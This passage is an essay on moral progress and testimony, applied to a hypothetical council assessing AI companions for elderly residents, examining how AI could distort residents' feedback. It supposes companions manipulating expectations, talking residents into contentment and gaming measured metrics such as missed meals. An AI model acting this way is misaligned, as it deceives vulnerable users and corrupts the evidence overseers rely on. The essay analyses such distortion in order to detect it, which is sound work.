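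Affected people also corrected their allies. White abolitionists tended to present slavery as a problem of cruelty and deprivation, which made pity and protection seem the right response. Black abolitionists answered that they wanted dignity and full political and legal rights. People who have never depended on pity may easily miss how much is wrong with it.

Tam thinks Anderson's account fits one of Anderson's own examples badly. Between 1787 and 1807, campaigners persuaded the British Parliament to outlaw the slave trade. The people who organized the campaign, signed its petitions and boycotted sugar were mostly white Britons, with a small minority of Black abolitionists that included the formerly enslaved writers Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano. Tam also argues that most Britons already knew slavery was wrong. The trade's defenders in Parliament avoided questions of justice and talked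 about the national economy. People went along with the trade because others did, and the campaign succeeded by making the trade a matter of national honor.

The career of John Newton, a devout Christian who captained slave ships, fits either account. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* reports, following Anderson, that Newton had no scruples about the slave trade until the abolition movement challenged it. Tam replies that Newton may have changed his mind earlier and kept quiet until 1788, when he published a pamphlet about what he had seen.

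Tam's case is strong for the slave trade but weaker for slavery itself, which Parliament did not vote to abolish until 1833. In the 1820s, enslaved people across the empire were bringing legal complaints against owners and overseers. The case files reached the Colonial Office in London, and abolitionists used them to press for emancipation. Officials learned things from these files that they could not have learned from a debate about national honor. But Tam is right that knowledge may change nothing while people expect each other to carry on as before. Several council members might privately doubt the companions and still vote for them.

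### What freed people did with their freedom

In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats the replacements for slavery as experiments in living, because every society that abolished slavery had to try out some form of free labor.

Planters in the French colonies were sure that the experiment would fail. The Marquis de Lafayette had tried to employ freed workers on his estates in Guiana. The historian Dorigny quotes a former colonial administrator who thought that Africans cared for freedom only if it came with idleness, and that Lafayette had not understood this. In 1793, two years into a huge slave revolt, the French commissioners Sonthonax and Polverel abolished slavery in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti. They required most freed people to stay on the plantations in return for a share of the revenue. Workers pressed for a shorter week so they could tend their own gardens, and women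 objected to receiving smaller shares than men. Later rulers used laws and soldiers to try to keep the plantations going, but most Haitians eventually became small farmers.

After abolishing slavery, Britain made freed people in Jamaica keep working for their former owners, mostly without pay, from 1834 to 1838 under a system called "apprenticeship". When apprenticeship ended, many planters charged high rents for cottages and gardens so that people would need wages. Many freed people instead moved away, founded villages, grew food and kept their wives and children out of the cane fields. Jamaica's sugar output fell by about half.

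Edward Philbrick, a Northern investor, stocked plantation stores at Port Royal with fine goods. *Port Royal Experiment*, an encyclopedia article, explains that he hoped to make freed people want cash. They wanted land more. In January 1865 General William T. Sherman asked twenty Black ministers in Savannah, Georgia, what they understood by freedom. Their spokesman, Garrison Frazier, who had bought his own freedom, said it meant being placed where they could "reap the fruit of our own labor", and that the best way to do this was to have land. Four days later Sherman set aside land along the coast for freed families. Within months President Andrew Johnson let planters reclaim much of it, and in 1866 the army drove out people who refused to sign agreements with white owners.

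Elsewhere in the South, many landowners wanted to keep gangs of workers under an overseer. Freed people resisted, and sharecropping spread as a compromise. As PBS describes it, the landowner supplied land, a mule, a plow and seed, and a family did the work in return for part of the crop. This sounded better than working in a gang and gave the family some reward for its effort. But the family had to borrow for food and medicine until the harvest, and many never got out of debt.

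Outsiders often saw what freed people did and misunderstood why they did it. The examples below come mainly from Tam's summary of Anderson's work:

| What outsiders saw | How many of them explained it | What they had missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plantations produced less | Freed people could not manage without masters | Families were growing food for themselves |
| People worked shorter hours | They were lazy | Slavery had left many of them injured or exhausted, and they wanted time with their families |
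| People refused to work in gangs | They did not understand free labor | They had escaped one master and did not want another |

White Americans should have recognized this wish for independence. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *After Slavery* explains that Northerners before the war credited their prosperity to widespread ownership of productive property. Their model of a free man was an independent farmer. When freed people tried to live by this ideal, many of the same Northerners told them to work for wages. Freed people also valued parts of freedom that crop yields could not measure. *The Meaning of Freedom*, a history text from W. W. Norton, records that they built churches outside white control and flocked to schools, and that a freedman in Mississippi called education "the next best thing to liberty".

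Anderson concludes that freed people's participation produced more freedom in all three countries than the arguments of many white abolitionists would have. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, but the direction of its effect is clear enough, because freed people kept asking for more independence than officials had planned to give them. Their participation had less effect on other people's beliefs, and Anderson claims only that freed people partly corrected racist perceptions. In the United States, freed people also lost most of the land they had been promised.

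A fall in sugar output showed that emancipation had failed if its purpose was to produce sugar, but was closer to a success if people were meant to run their own lives. The town council could misread its own figures in the same way. If residents switch off their companions every Sunday, an official might suspect a technical fault, but a resident might explain that Sunday is when her son used to call, and she doesn't want to be talking if the phone rings.

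### Can the process show that a change was progress?

Almost everyone now regards abolition as progress, but their approval is partly a result of abolition, and people who grew up in slave societies often approved of slavery. In *Interview by Simon Cushing* (2014), Anderson asks whether we can identify progress from how moral beliefs changed, without assuming that current beliefs are right. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she answers that people have reason to consider a change progress if they reached it by learning or discovery, and she names two ways of doing so: reducing bias and carrying out experiments in living.

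Anderson models her argument on medical trials. Researchers keep doctors and patients from knowing who received the real drug, because wishful thinking could affect what they report. People can see why this makes a trial more trustworthy even if they do not know whether the drug works. Anderson thinks that involving the people at the bottom of a society similarly makes moral conclusions more trustworthy, though it does not guarantee they are true.

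The obvious objection is that people decide which processes are good by whether they already like the outcomes. Researchers can compare blinded with unblinded trials and measure the difference, but moral inquiry offers no such comparison. If people trust the process because it led to abolition, and trust abolition because of the process, they are arguing in a circle. Abolition is also Anderson's main illustration, so it can't serve as an independent test of her criteria.

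Many of the errors were factual, which removes part of the circularity. Someone with no opinion about slavery could have checked whether enslaved people were as contented as their owners claimed, or whether they would take revenge once freed. No wave of revenge followed the end of apprenticeship in Jamaica, although planters were right that sugar production would fall. Evidence from enslaved people improved the answers to such questions, whatever anyone thought about the morality of slavery.

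The process still rests on a moral assumption, which Anderson states openly. She thinks morality consists of principles that people can will together, so it matters whether those who live under an arrangement accept it. Someone who believed that some people are natural masters would deny that ignoring slaves was a bias. But slaveholders rarely relied on that belief alone. They also insisted that their slaves were happy, an argument that assumed the slaves' happiness mattered and so made the slaves' own evidence relevant.

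It is harder to tell which movements show that people are learning. When Cushing points out that the National Rifle Association uses methods British abolitionists invented, Anderson agrees that social movements are not inherently progressive. She suggests asking whether a movement is "speaking truth to power". This test helps little, because people must already know what is true to apply it, and the slaveholders who rebelled in 1861 also saw themselves as resisting a stronger government. Two other questions are easier to answer without taking sides: whether the movement brought in evidence from people others had left out, and whether its members changed course when their predictions failed.

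American Prohibition is a useful test of these criteria because few people now admire its outcome. The campaign against alcohol drew on the real suffering of heavy drinkers' wives and children, who had little power at home or in elections. A national ban took effect in 1920, and the country repealed it in 1933 after living with the results. The campaign did fairly well on the first question, so the criteria don't just favor movements whose goals people still share. The repeal also counts as learning under the criteria. Meeting them is a reason for confidence in a conclusion, but later evidence can outweigh it.

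Philip Kitcher, another philosopher in Dewey's tradition, sets stricter conditions in his 2021 book *Moral Progress*. He asks what people would agree to in an ideal conversation that included everyone affected, or their representatives, and used the best available information. The participants would also be mutually engaged, meaning that each would look for a solution everyone could live with. Real conversations fall short of this ideal to varying degrees.

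Kitcher's conditions help where Anderson's test is weakest. The slaveholders' rebellion fails them badly, because its leaders were not looking for anything their slaves could accept. But the conditions do not explain how to get unwilling people to listen, a problem that Anderson's strikes, escapes and boycotts address. Mutual engagement is also a moral ideal, so Kitcher still assumes that everyone counts. And none of the conditions directly requires participants to have formed their views separately, so even a friendly and well-informed town meeting about the companions could end in circular agreement.

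In *Making Space for Justice*, Moody-Adams describes the work of social movements as "engaged moral inquiry". She argues that injustice is more than the absence of justice, and that people can understand it only by looking closely at how others experience it. She concludes from the history of these movements that justice requires both respect and compassion, a combination she calls humane regard. The Black abolitionists' complaint about pity supports this conclusion, since pity is compassion without respect.

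Moody-Adams also separates progressive movements from regressive ones, which she says often begin as a backlash and reflect panic and fear. This describes many cruel movements accurately, but it isn't enough to tell whether a particular movement is right. People who rebelled against slavery were afraid too, and people who join a backlash may be responding to a real harm that reformers overlooked. To judge a movement, someone has to examine what the frightened people say is happening to them.

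### Why testimony often fails to arrive

Including people in a conversation achieves little if nobody believes them. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. One of her examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man, despite strong evidence that he is innocent. Real courts could be worse, since many slave states barred Black people from testifying against white people.

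Anderson argues in *The epistemology of justice* that such injustice helps keep unjust institutions in place by entrenching distorted views of the world. Slavery encouraged white people to think of Black people as unreliable, and this belief then discredited the witnesses who knew most about slavery.

A small calculation shows how much difference prejudice can make. Suppose a resident is four times as likely to complain if the companions are doing harm as if they are not. A council that starts out thinking harm is as likely as not should be 80 percent sure of it after one complaint. But if the council believes that old people complain about everything, it might treat a complaint as only 1.25 times as likely if there is harm. One complaint would then make it 56 percent sure, and it would need about seven separate complaints to reach 80 percent. If it thinks complaints are equally likely either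 way, no number of them will change its mind.

This helps explain why Anderson puts so much emphasis on how many people object and on the actions they take at personal risk. When each signature is given less weight, a mass petition can partly make up for it. When listeners give people's words no weight at all, those people may still be able to show by escaping or going on strike that something is wrong.

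Testimony can also fail because people never give it. In the interview, Cushing and Anderson recall that while the Supreme Court was deciding a case on gay rights, Justice Lewis Powell told a clerk that he did not know any gay people. The clerk was gay and did not tell him. Anderson thinks attitudes changed quickly once large numbers of gay people came out, because other people discovered that they already knew and trusted someone gay. She treats coming out as something the movement organized, and it worked by getting testimony to people who were ready to believe it.

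People sometimes lack the words for what they experience. Before American feminists began using the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s, many women had trouble explaining what was happening to them at work, even to themselves. Fricker calls this hermeneutical injustice, and Moody-Adams counts naming such wrongs among the main tasks of a movement. A resident may have no word for what he misses in pleasant conversations with a companion that will never need anything from him, and he may not find one if he takes his vocabulary from the companion.

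### What a practice does and whether it is right

Suppose a resident tells the council that she has gone weeks without anyone touching her hand since the visits stopped, and that the town was wrong to stop them. The council should treat these claims differently. She knows best what the change has done to her. But whether the town was wrong also depends on what the visits cost, who else needed the money and how to weigh their needs against hers, and she may know less about those things than the council does.

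Some philosophers think testimony about right and wrong can be just as good as testimony about anything else. Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, describes Jimmy, who serves on a hiring committee with several women. The women notice signs of sexism that he can't detect in some applicants, so he defers to them. Jones argues that Jimmy learns a moral fact by being told it, much as a child learns that Jupiter is the largest planet.

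Jimmy is clearly right to listen. But the women seem to be better placed than him mainly to notice what the applicants do, such as addressing every technical answer to him. Once they point this out, he may be able to judge it for himself. If he still disagreed, they would need to give reasons, and their experience alone might not settle the disagreement.

Jones also points out that mathematics has child prodigies and morality does not. He takes this as a sign that people acquire moral knowledge by being taught it. But children's inexperience would explain the difference equally well. Besides having had little instruction, they have had little experience of illness, dependence, betrayal or work, and cleverness can't replace it.

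Moral testimony has a further weakness, which Jones calls justification laundering. A person makes a claim without good grounds, others repeat it, and it comes back to the person as apparent support. In the town, a resident might remark to his companion that visits are a burden on busy families. The companion repeats the idea to his neighbor, who tells him the next day that she thinks so too. He now feels more confident, although nobody has asked a family. Reports of experience can circulate this way too, but unlike opinions about what is right, they can be traced back to a particular event by asking who went without a visit and when.

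Testimony about what a practice does to someone is therefore the stronger outside input. It depends more on the speaker's life and less on the values in dispute, and other people can often check part of it. The chatbot in the study by Teng and colleagues changed people's moral ratings in brief conversations, but it could not have changed past events in their lives, such as whether anyone had visited them that week.

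The line between the two is not sharp, because words like "humiliating" and "neglected" describe and judge at once. Affected people's moral claims also suggest what to look for. The demand for rights instead of pity drew attention to a harm that white abolitionists had not been counting, and others could then ask whether life under a kind protector really was degrading. Likewise, the council should treat the resident's claim that the town was wrong as a reason to find out what it has overlooked.

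### When affected people disagree

The people affected by a practice rarely all agree about it. In Savannah, Sherman also asked the ministers whether freed people would rather live scattered among white people or in settlements of their own. Frazier preferred separate settlements because he expected prejudice in the South to last for years. Everyone else agreed with him except James Lynch, who thought the races should live together. Lynch had been born free in Baltimore and had spent only two years in the region. His different experience may have led him to see possibilities that men who had lived under slavery in Georgia had less reason to expect.

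In Haiti the disagreement turned violent. Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who came to rule the colony, used the army to keep people on the plantations, partly because exports paid for the soldiers who protected emancipation. In 1801 plantation workers rebelled. Toussaint blamed his adopted nephew Moïse, a general who had opposed the harsh labor rules, and had him shot. Both sides had known slavery and hated it, but Toussaint now held the kind of power that Anderson thinks distorts judgment, while the workers cut the cane. People who once suffered from a practice are therefore not always good witnesses to what replaces it.

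These examples suggest asking what the disagreement is about before counting votes. If one resident loves her companion and another can't bear his, both reports may be accurate, and the council could keep companions for those who want them and visits for everyone else. An average satisfaction score would hide the second resident's objection. If residents agree about what has happened to them but disagree about what the town owes them, more testimony of the same kind won't help, and they need to argue about principles.

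People's judgment of a practice depends partly on what they can compare it with, which is why the town's trial asks residents who have recently lived both ways. People may have lowered their expectations to fit what they have, so a contented majority is not a reason to dismiss a few detailed complaints. The people who complain may be unusual, but they may also be the only ones who still remember what they lost.

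### Those who cannot testify

Anderson's account is least helpful for those who can't organize or speak. If moral progress always required the victims to resist, nobody could have passed laws to protect children or animals. Tam's point about British abolition suggests that people can act effectively on behalf of others. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal advocacy groups, compares the British campaigners to people who now speak for animals. But white abolitionists misunderstood what enslaved people wanted until Black abolitionists corrected them, and animals can't correct their advocates in words.

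Behavior can provide some of the evidence that testimony does. A hen that is about to lay will push through a heavy door to reach a nest box, and researchers can measure how much weight she is willing to move. She acts despite the difficulty, as a slave does in escaping, so her behavior is better evidence of what matters to her than an observer's guess. But it shows only what she wants among the options she can perceive. She can't ask for a life she has never known, or show that a food she likes will make her ill.

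Adults have discounted infants' protests even when they were loud. Until the 1980s many doctors operated on newborns with little or no anesthetic, partly because they took the babies' reactions for reflexes. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial in which premature babies who received a strong painkiller for heart surgery had a smaller stress response and fewer complications than those who did not. Doctors needed to stop explaining away the reactions they could see, even though the babies couldn't describe their pain. The same applies to residents of the town who have dementia. Whether a resident eats, sleeps, or grows calm when a familiar person comes in is evidence even if he can't answer a survey.

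Future people can't give even this kind of evidence. People today can predict that future people will need food, health and company, and can look at how earlier decisions affected those who came later. But by the time the people concerned can say whether a prediction was right, it may be too late to change course. The council could reduce this risk by keeping the visiting service running on a small scale. Residents who grow old in the town forty years from now could then try both kinds of company and say how they differ.

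## At which points could AI influence falsify the feedback?

By the time the council reads that a resident is content, the information has passed through five stages. Something happened to her, such as a week without visitors. She felt a certain way about it, decided what the feeling meant, and answered a question. Then somebody collected her answer and delivered it. AI could alter the information at any stage:

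| Stage | In the town | How AI could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Living conditions | Who visits, what a resident eats, how long a fall goes unnoticed | The town relies on the companions and ends its visits, so residents have nothing to compare them with |
| Felt response | How lonely an evening feels | The companion changes what the resident expects or wants from an evening |
| Interpretation | What he thinks the feeling means | The companion suggests that he is only tired |
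| Report | What he says when someone asks | The companion helps him word his answer |
| Collection | What reaches the council | Software summarizes the answers, or invents the people who gave them |

Careful work at the later stages can't repair errors from the earlier ones. If a resident's companion has talked him into feeling content, an interviewer who writes down his exact words will accurately record that contentment. Errors at the end are easier to fix, because someone can ask the residents again if the council's software garbles their answers.

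### Living conditions and the records they leave

AI does not falsify feedback by really improving a resident's life, but living conditions give misleading feedback when AI improves only the part that someone measures. For example, if the council counts missed meals only on days when a nurse calls, an AI companion could remind residents to eat only on those days. Living conditions also mislead when AI removes the alternatives, because a resident with no other company has little basis for judging the company he has.

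The best protection is a comparison group of people the AI has not reached. The town's trial lacks one because all 400 residents in it keep their companions. It can show what visits add, but not how two years with a companion have affected everyone's idea of a good evening. The council could follow a few hundred people in a neighboring town without companions, or give companions to a randomly chosen half of a waiting list. Such groups are never perfectly separate, since people on the waiting list have neighbors who talk to companions. Comparison groups may also become hard to find once almost everyone talks to some AI.

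Living conditions also leave records that don't depend on anyone's mood. A satisfaction rating passes through all five stages, while a death goes almost directly from the first to the last. But people can misread an accurate record too:

| Evidence | How AI could change the record but not the life behind it | How people could misread an accurate record |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction ratings | Cheer the resident up just before the question, or word the question | They credit the companion for a good mood that came from a sunny week |
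| Deaths | Hardly at all | They blame the companions for a bad winter, or the winter for the companions |
| Illness | Persuade residents that a symptom is not worth mentioning to a doctor | Companions that detect falls produce more recorded falls, which looks like harm |
| Lost income | Very little, since employers and banks keep the records | A daughter works fewer hours so that she can check on her father, and officials put it down to the local economy |

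Deaths are also slow and imprecise evidence. If 10 of 200 residents would normally die in a year, chance alone will produce 14 or more deaths in more than one year in ten, so a scheme that killed two extra people would go unnoticed. And someone can be lonely for twenty years without any effect on his medical records.

The council therefore needs to look at both kinds of evidence together. Suppose 140 of 200 residents are satisfied, and over the next year 20 of the dissatisfied residents die or move away. The satisfaction rate rises from 70 to 78 percent, although nobody's life has improved.

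### Expectation can change what people feel

Expectation affects even pain, which seems to be a feeling that nobody could be talked out of. *Neurobiological and neurochemical mechanisms of placebo analgesia* describes an experiment in which volunteers felt heat on their skin while receiving remifentanil, a strong opioid. The heat hurt less when they knew the infusion had started than when they didn't. When the experimenters falsely told them it had stopped, the relief almost disappeared. According to the review article *Reframing pain*, positive expectations doubled the drug's effect, and expectation may account for up to half of people's short-term response to painkillers.

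The volunteers probably felt less pain, rather than just reporting less to please the experimenters, because positive expectations activate a system in the brain that regulates pain.

Other experiments show that what people expect or feel is not always easy to change. In *Opioid analgesia alters corticospinal coupling along the descending pain system*, remifentanil reduced pain ratings by about 30 percent, and what researchers told participants about their chances of receiving it made no significant difference. In *Modulating Placebo Effects in Clinical Trials*, researchers trained study staff to raise or lower patients' expectations, but neither the expectations nor the pain changed significantly.

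An AI companion has far more opportunities than an experimenter to shape a person's expectations. *Translating knowledge on placebo and nocebo effects into clinical practice* lists three sources of expectations about treatment: past experience, information from health workers, and seeing other people get better. A companion could give a resident information every evening and tell him about neighbors who are happier now.

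If it makes his evenings feel less lonely, the council should count that relief as a real benefit. But the council can then learn less from his mood about the rest of his life. Similarly, a patient who expects to feel better may be in less pain from a broken hip even though it hasn't healed.

The council can partly guard against a brief lift of this kind by waiting until the next afternoon to ask about an evening, or by asking after several days without the companion.

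### Preferences that shrink to fit

Delay does not help against a slower change, in which people stop wanting what they can't have. The result is an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk or shifted to fit the options a person has. The philosopher Jon Elster uses the example of Aesop's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In the opening pages of *Sour Grapes*, Elster distinguishes the fox from a Buddhist who trains himself to want less, because a drive that the fox doesn't notice adjusts his desires to what he can get.

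Elster uses the fox to argue against utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. They would have to say that the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour. If people's wants could adapt without limit, any policy would satisfy them. Satisfaction would then fail the first condition for an outside input, because it could never count against any policy.

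According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster's definition of adaptive preferences concerns only how they formed, not whether the person's life is going well. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* distinguishes Elster's objection that these preferences are not autonomous from Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's main worry that people who have adapted to deprivation will seem to be doing well when they are not.

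Sen's best-known evidence is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, a year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5 percent of the widows did, although widows in that society were generally worse off. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, who were malnourished and had no reliable clean water but seemed not to resent it. After a government program encouraged them to think about their situation, they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. They also became much more discontented, so the program would have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey.

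The water was dirty, and anyone could test it, including people who had never heard of the program. This is the reply to a skeptic who could say that the program manufactured the women's discontent, just as a companion might manufacture contentment. To tell whether an influence has informed people or misled them, someone has to compare what they now believe with the conditions they live in.

Adaptation can also be good, as when a pianist loses her hearing and comes to love painting. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and distinguishes good ones from bad ones by the person's own appraisal. This test respects people's judgment, but it assumes that the appraisal is more independent than the preference. If an AI companion helped a resident decide that visitors were tiring, and he then discusses with it whether he is right, his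 appraisal adds little evidence that he is.

Two measures would help the town detect adaptation. First, the council could ask residents what they want before the companions arrive, and ask again later. Someone who used to look forward to Sundays and now calls visitors a nuisance may have changed his mind for good reasons, but the council will at least know that he changed it. Second, the council could restore visits, as the town's trial does for its final month. A resident who then asks to keep them probably did not find them so tiring after all. If he still doesn't want them, he may have truly changed, or his friendships may have lapsed for so long that a month can't revive them.

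### What people make of a feeling

A resident who feels low on Sunday evening could put it down to the weather, his age, his medicine or the fact that nobody visited. An AI companion can influence which explanation he chooses without lying, by mentioning some more often than others.

Language models may favor the wrong explanations for how satisfied people are with their lives. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) had four models estimate the life satisfaction of 64,000 people in 64 countries from facts about their lives, and compared the estimates with the people's own answers. All four models gave too little weight to how free people felt, and three gave too much to education. The experiment did not test advice, and the models are now old, but a companion with similar biases might recommend an evening class to a resident who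 is unhappy because nobody consulted him before canceling the visits.

The safest protection is to collect the facts before anyone explains them. A resident can note each day who visited, what he ate and how he slept. Someone who has never used an AI companion can then look for patterns. Residents could also meet regularly without their companions present, and might find words for what they miss, as women did when they named sexual harassment.

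### Who is answering?

At the report stage, the council has to know whether a person gave the answer. A survey that arrives through the companion, or that the companion helps to fill in, mixes the resident's view with the companion's wording. A program can also fill in an online survey with nobody present.

AI-written survey answers seem to be rare so far. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, in which fewer than 1 percent contained text that a human probably hadn't written. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, about 16 percent of 400 responses did. The flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripts, because they were poor, while real chatbots did better than humans on nearly all of the study's quality measures. The survey company Prolific paid for the study and built the detector,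 which outsiders can't examine. In a test, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by humans. The study's lead author expects that the share of AI answers could change quickly.

The town can protect the report by opening a separate channel, such as a nurse who asks in person or a telephone line independent of the companions. Comparing the two channels also reveals influence. If residents sound much happier when they answer through the companion than when they talk to the nurse, the council knows that at least one channel is distorting their answers.

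### Respondents who do not exist

The people who collect feedback can also replace the respondents with language models. Researchers and companies now ask these models to answer surveys in the role of a person with given traits, such as age, income and politics. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reviews encouraging early results. In one study, researchers gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real participants in an American election survey, and its answers matched the human pattern with correlations of 0.90 to 0.94.

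Models can match the overall pattern of people's answers more easily than they can beat a simple non-AI baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models' answers with real answers to an American survey of attitudes and a survey of values in 63 countries. It also tested, as most earlier studies had not, whether a model could beat a simple table of the most common answer among people of each type. No model beat the table on the American questions. On the questions about values, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the non-AI baseline.

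The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political leaning explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67 percent of the variation in the models' answers. Larger models were no better. Chen and colleagues tested only models given a short list of personal characteristics, so richer descriptions or special training might improve the results.

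For the town, it matters most whether synthetic respondents would reveal that someone is suffering. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that the models made their largest errors about the people least satisfied with their lives. The models' estimates were also less accurate for poorer countries, about which they have less text to learn from.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) concludes that researchers should validate synthetic respondents and not treat them as direct substitutes for people. But validation can't fully solve the town's problem. A model bases its answers on what people have already written and said, and few people have written about growing old with an AI companion. Even if a model predicted last year's survey perfectly, the council would have to ask the residents to find out whether it was still right this year. A synthetic resident also doesn't live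 in the town, so events there can't change its answers unless someone observes them and tells the model.

### Testimony that nobody gave

*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes a 2025 test by the United Nations University of "Amina", an avatar of an invented woman in the Metche camp in Chad, which houses refugees from the war in Sudan. AI agents gathered reports, literature and social media posts about people like her, and a language model used this material to answer questions in her voice. Albrecht asked the avatar 20 questions from surveys of real refugees. The avatar had not seen these surveys, and 16 of its answers matched the refugees' most common answer.

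That score is less impressive than it sounds. Two of the questions asked whether most of the refugees were women and children, and two more relied on the same figure about children without schools. The mistakes are revealing:

| Question | What the real refugees' answers showed | What the avatar answered |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have anemia? | Over 80 percent had it | No diagnosis, but many in the camp are at risk |
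| Are you vaccinated against measles? | 96.4 percent were | Not sure, because the records are missing |
| Have you received an education? | 77 percent of women had not | Yes, some schooling in Sudan |
| Did your children attend school in Sudan in 2023? | 54 percent of households said no | Yes, and they loved learning |

An aid worker who relied on the avatar would have overestimated how much schooling most of these families had. The scoring method would also give 100 percent to a persona that always gave the majority's answer, but that persona would never raise complaints that only a few people have, which are often the ones officials most need to hear.

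Albrecht argues that a persona may be better than nothing where war or disease makes surveys impossible. He also recommends that refugee-led organizations have the power to approve or change it. In *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (2025), he reports that aid workers at a workshop raised serious objections, pointing out that refugees "are very capable of speaking for themselves". He acknowledges that personas could create an illusion of engagement.

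A similar problem arose in an Arizona court. Gabriel Horcasitas shot Christopher Pelkey dead during a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and ten people spoke in support of Pelkey at the sentencing in 2025. *After an Arizona man was shot* (OPB, 2025) reports that the court then saw a video of an AI-generated likeness of Pelkey, which first said that AI had recreated him and later forgave Horcasitas. *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026) reports that Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script and wanted it to move the judge. The judge said that the forgiveness felt genuine and gave Horcasitas ten and a half years, the longest term available.

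In September 2026 an appeals court threw out the sentence. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the court accepted the real footage in the video but found the synthetic part unreliable, because it presented words the sister had imagined as if they were the victim's. The disclosure at the start of the video did not fix this. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) quotes the judges, who wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what the family believed and what the victim thought.

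Nobody can say whether the video made the sentence longer or shorter. It expressed forgiveness, but the judge imposed more than the prosecutors had requested. The case clearly shows that an accurate label may not stop people from responding to a face and a voice. Wales says she is prepared to read the same words aloud at the new hearing. They were only ever evidence of what she believes about her brother, and the judge will then hear them that way.

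The town could follow the same rule by recording who said what and never letting an avatar speak for a resident who has died or has dementia. Residents should also help choose the questions, because a council that didn't think to ask about Sundays would learn nothing about them, however honestly it collected the answers.

### When a power produces its own approval

Suppose every stage after the felt response works perfectly. The residents sincerely approve of the companions and say so freely, and the council hears them. It may still be unfair for the council to cite their approval if the companions it bought are the reason they approve.

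The British philosopher Bernard Williams's "critical theory principle" applies to such cases. As Aytac (2022) explains it in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count if the same coercive power created that acceptance. For example, a ruler who drills his subjects into believing that he deserves to rule can't cite their belief as proof.

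Williams wrote about coercive power, and a companion does not coerce anyone. The council comes closer to coercion, because it can end the visits whether or not residents agree. His principle applies most clearly if the council does this and the companions then reconcile residents to the loss. It would apply much less if residents could easily refuse the companions and keep their visitors.

"Created" is harder to define. All values have causes, including parents, schools, friends and books. Most people who grew up in a democracy approve of democracy, partly because public schools taught them to. If that disqualified their approval, no government could be legitimate, and people would have to discard Williams's principle too, since someone taught them to find it convincing.

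In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they had come to hold it. A citizen who learns that her school taught her to value elections will probably still value them, because she can think of reasons that don't depend on the school. A resident might value his AI companion's company less if he learned that it praised that company every night because the developer had rewarded it for long conversations. The test is weaker if the companion has also shaped how he reacts to such discoveries.

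The town can avoid part of the difficulty by asking whether residents would have approved even if the scheme had been bad for them. A cause that works by letting residents see how the scheme is going doesn't weaken their approval as evidence. The town's question is narrower than Williams's, which concerns what gives one person the right to rule another. Aytac also argues that the principle conflicts with Williams's aim of drawing political standards from political life itself. The council doesn't need to settle that dispute to see that approval it would have obtained even for a bad scheme is poor evidence. If it discounts the residents' approval, it needs another argument for the scheme, though the scheme may still be good.

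### What a satisfied report is worth

Suppose a resident has a 0.8 probability of reporting satisfaction if the scheme is good for residents, and a 0.3 probability if it is bad. A satisfied report is then 2.67 times as likely under a good scheme as under a bad one. If the council initially thought good and bad equally likely, one such report should make it 73 percent confident that the scheme is good.

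Now suppose that in a share *m* of cases the AI produces satisfaction whatever the conditions are. The probabilities become:

P(satisfied | good) = m + (1 − m) × 0.8

P(satisfied | bad) = m + (1 − m) × 0.3

| Share of cases where AI produces satisfaction | Satisfied if the scheme is good | Satisfied if it is bad | Ratio | Complaints if it is good | Complaints if it is bad | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
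| None | 80% | 30% | 2.67 | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |
| Half | 90% | 65% | 1.38 | 10% | 35% | 3.5 |
| Nine-tenths | 98% | 93% | 1.05 | 2% | 7% | 3.5 |

When AI produces satisfaction in half of cases, one satisfied report should raise the council's confidence in the scheme only from 50 to 58 percent. In the last row, about 19 independent satisfied reports would provide as much evidence as one from someone the AI had not influenced. Complaints become rarer, but each remains just as informative. In every row, a complaint is still 3.5 times as likely under a bad scheme as under a good one, because the AI removes the same share of complaints in both cases.

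Counting complaints and ignoring praise would not show whether the scheme is good. If 40 of 400 residents complain, the scheme may be good, with AI producing satisfaction in half of cases, or bad, with AI producing satisfaction in six cases out of seven. To tell which, the council needs a separate estimate of AI's influence. It could ask a random group of residents to spend a few weeks without their companions and then talk to a nurse. If 30 percent of them were satisfied, compared with 65 percent of the others, the estimate would be about one half. It would be too high if some residents were unhappy only because they missed their companions.

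The calculation also assumes that AI influence is equally strong under good and bad schemes. This would be false if an AI companion had more influence on residents' loneliest evenings. If it produced satisfaction in nine-tenths of cases under a bad scheme but only half under a good one, 7 percent of residents would complain under the bad scheme and 10 percent under the good one, so a complaint would be slight evidence that the scheme was good.

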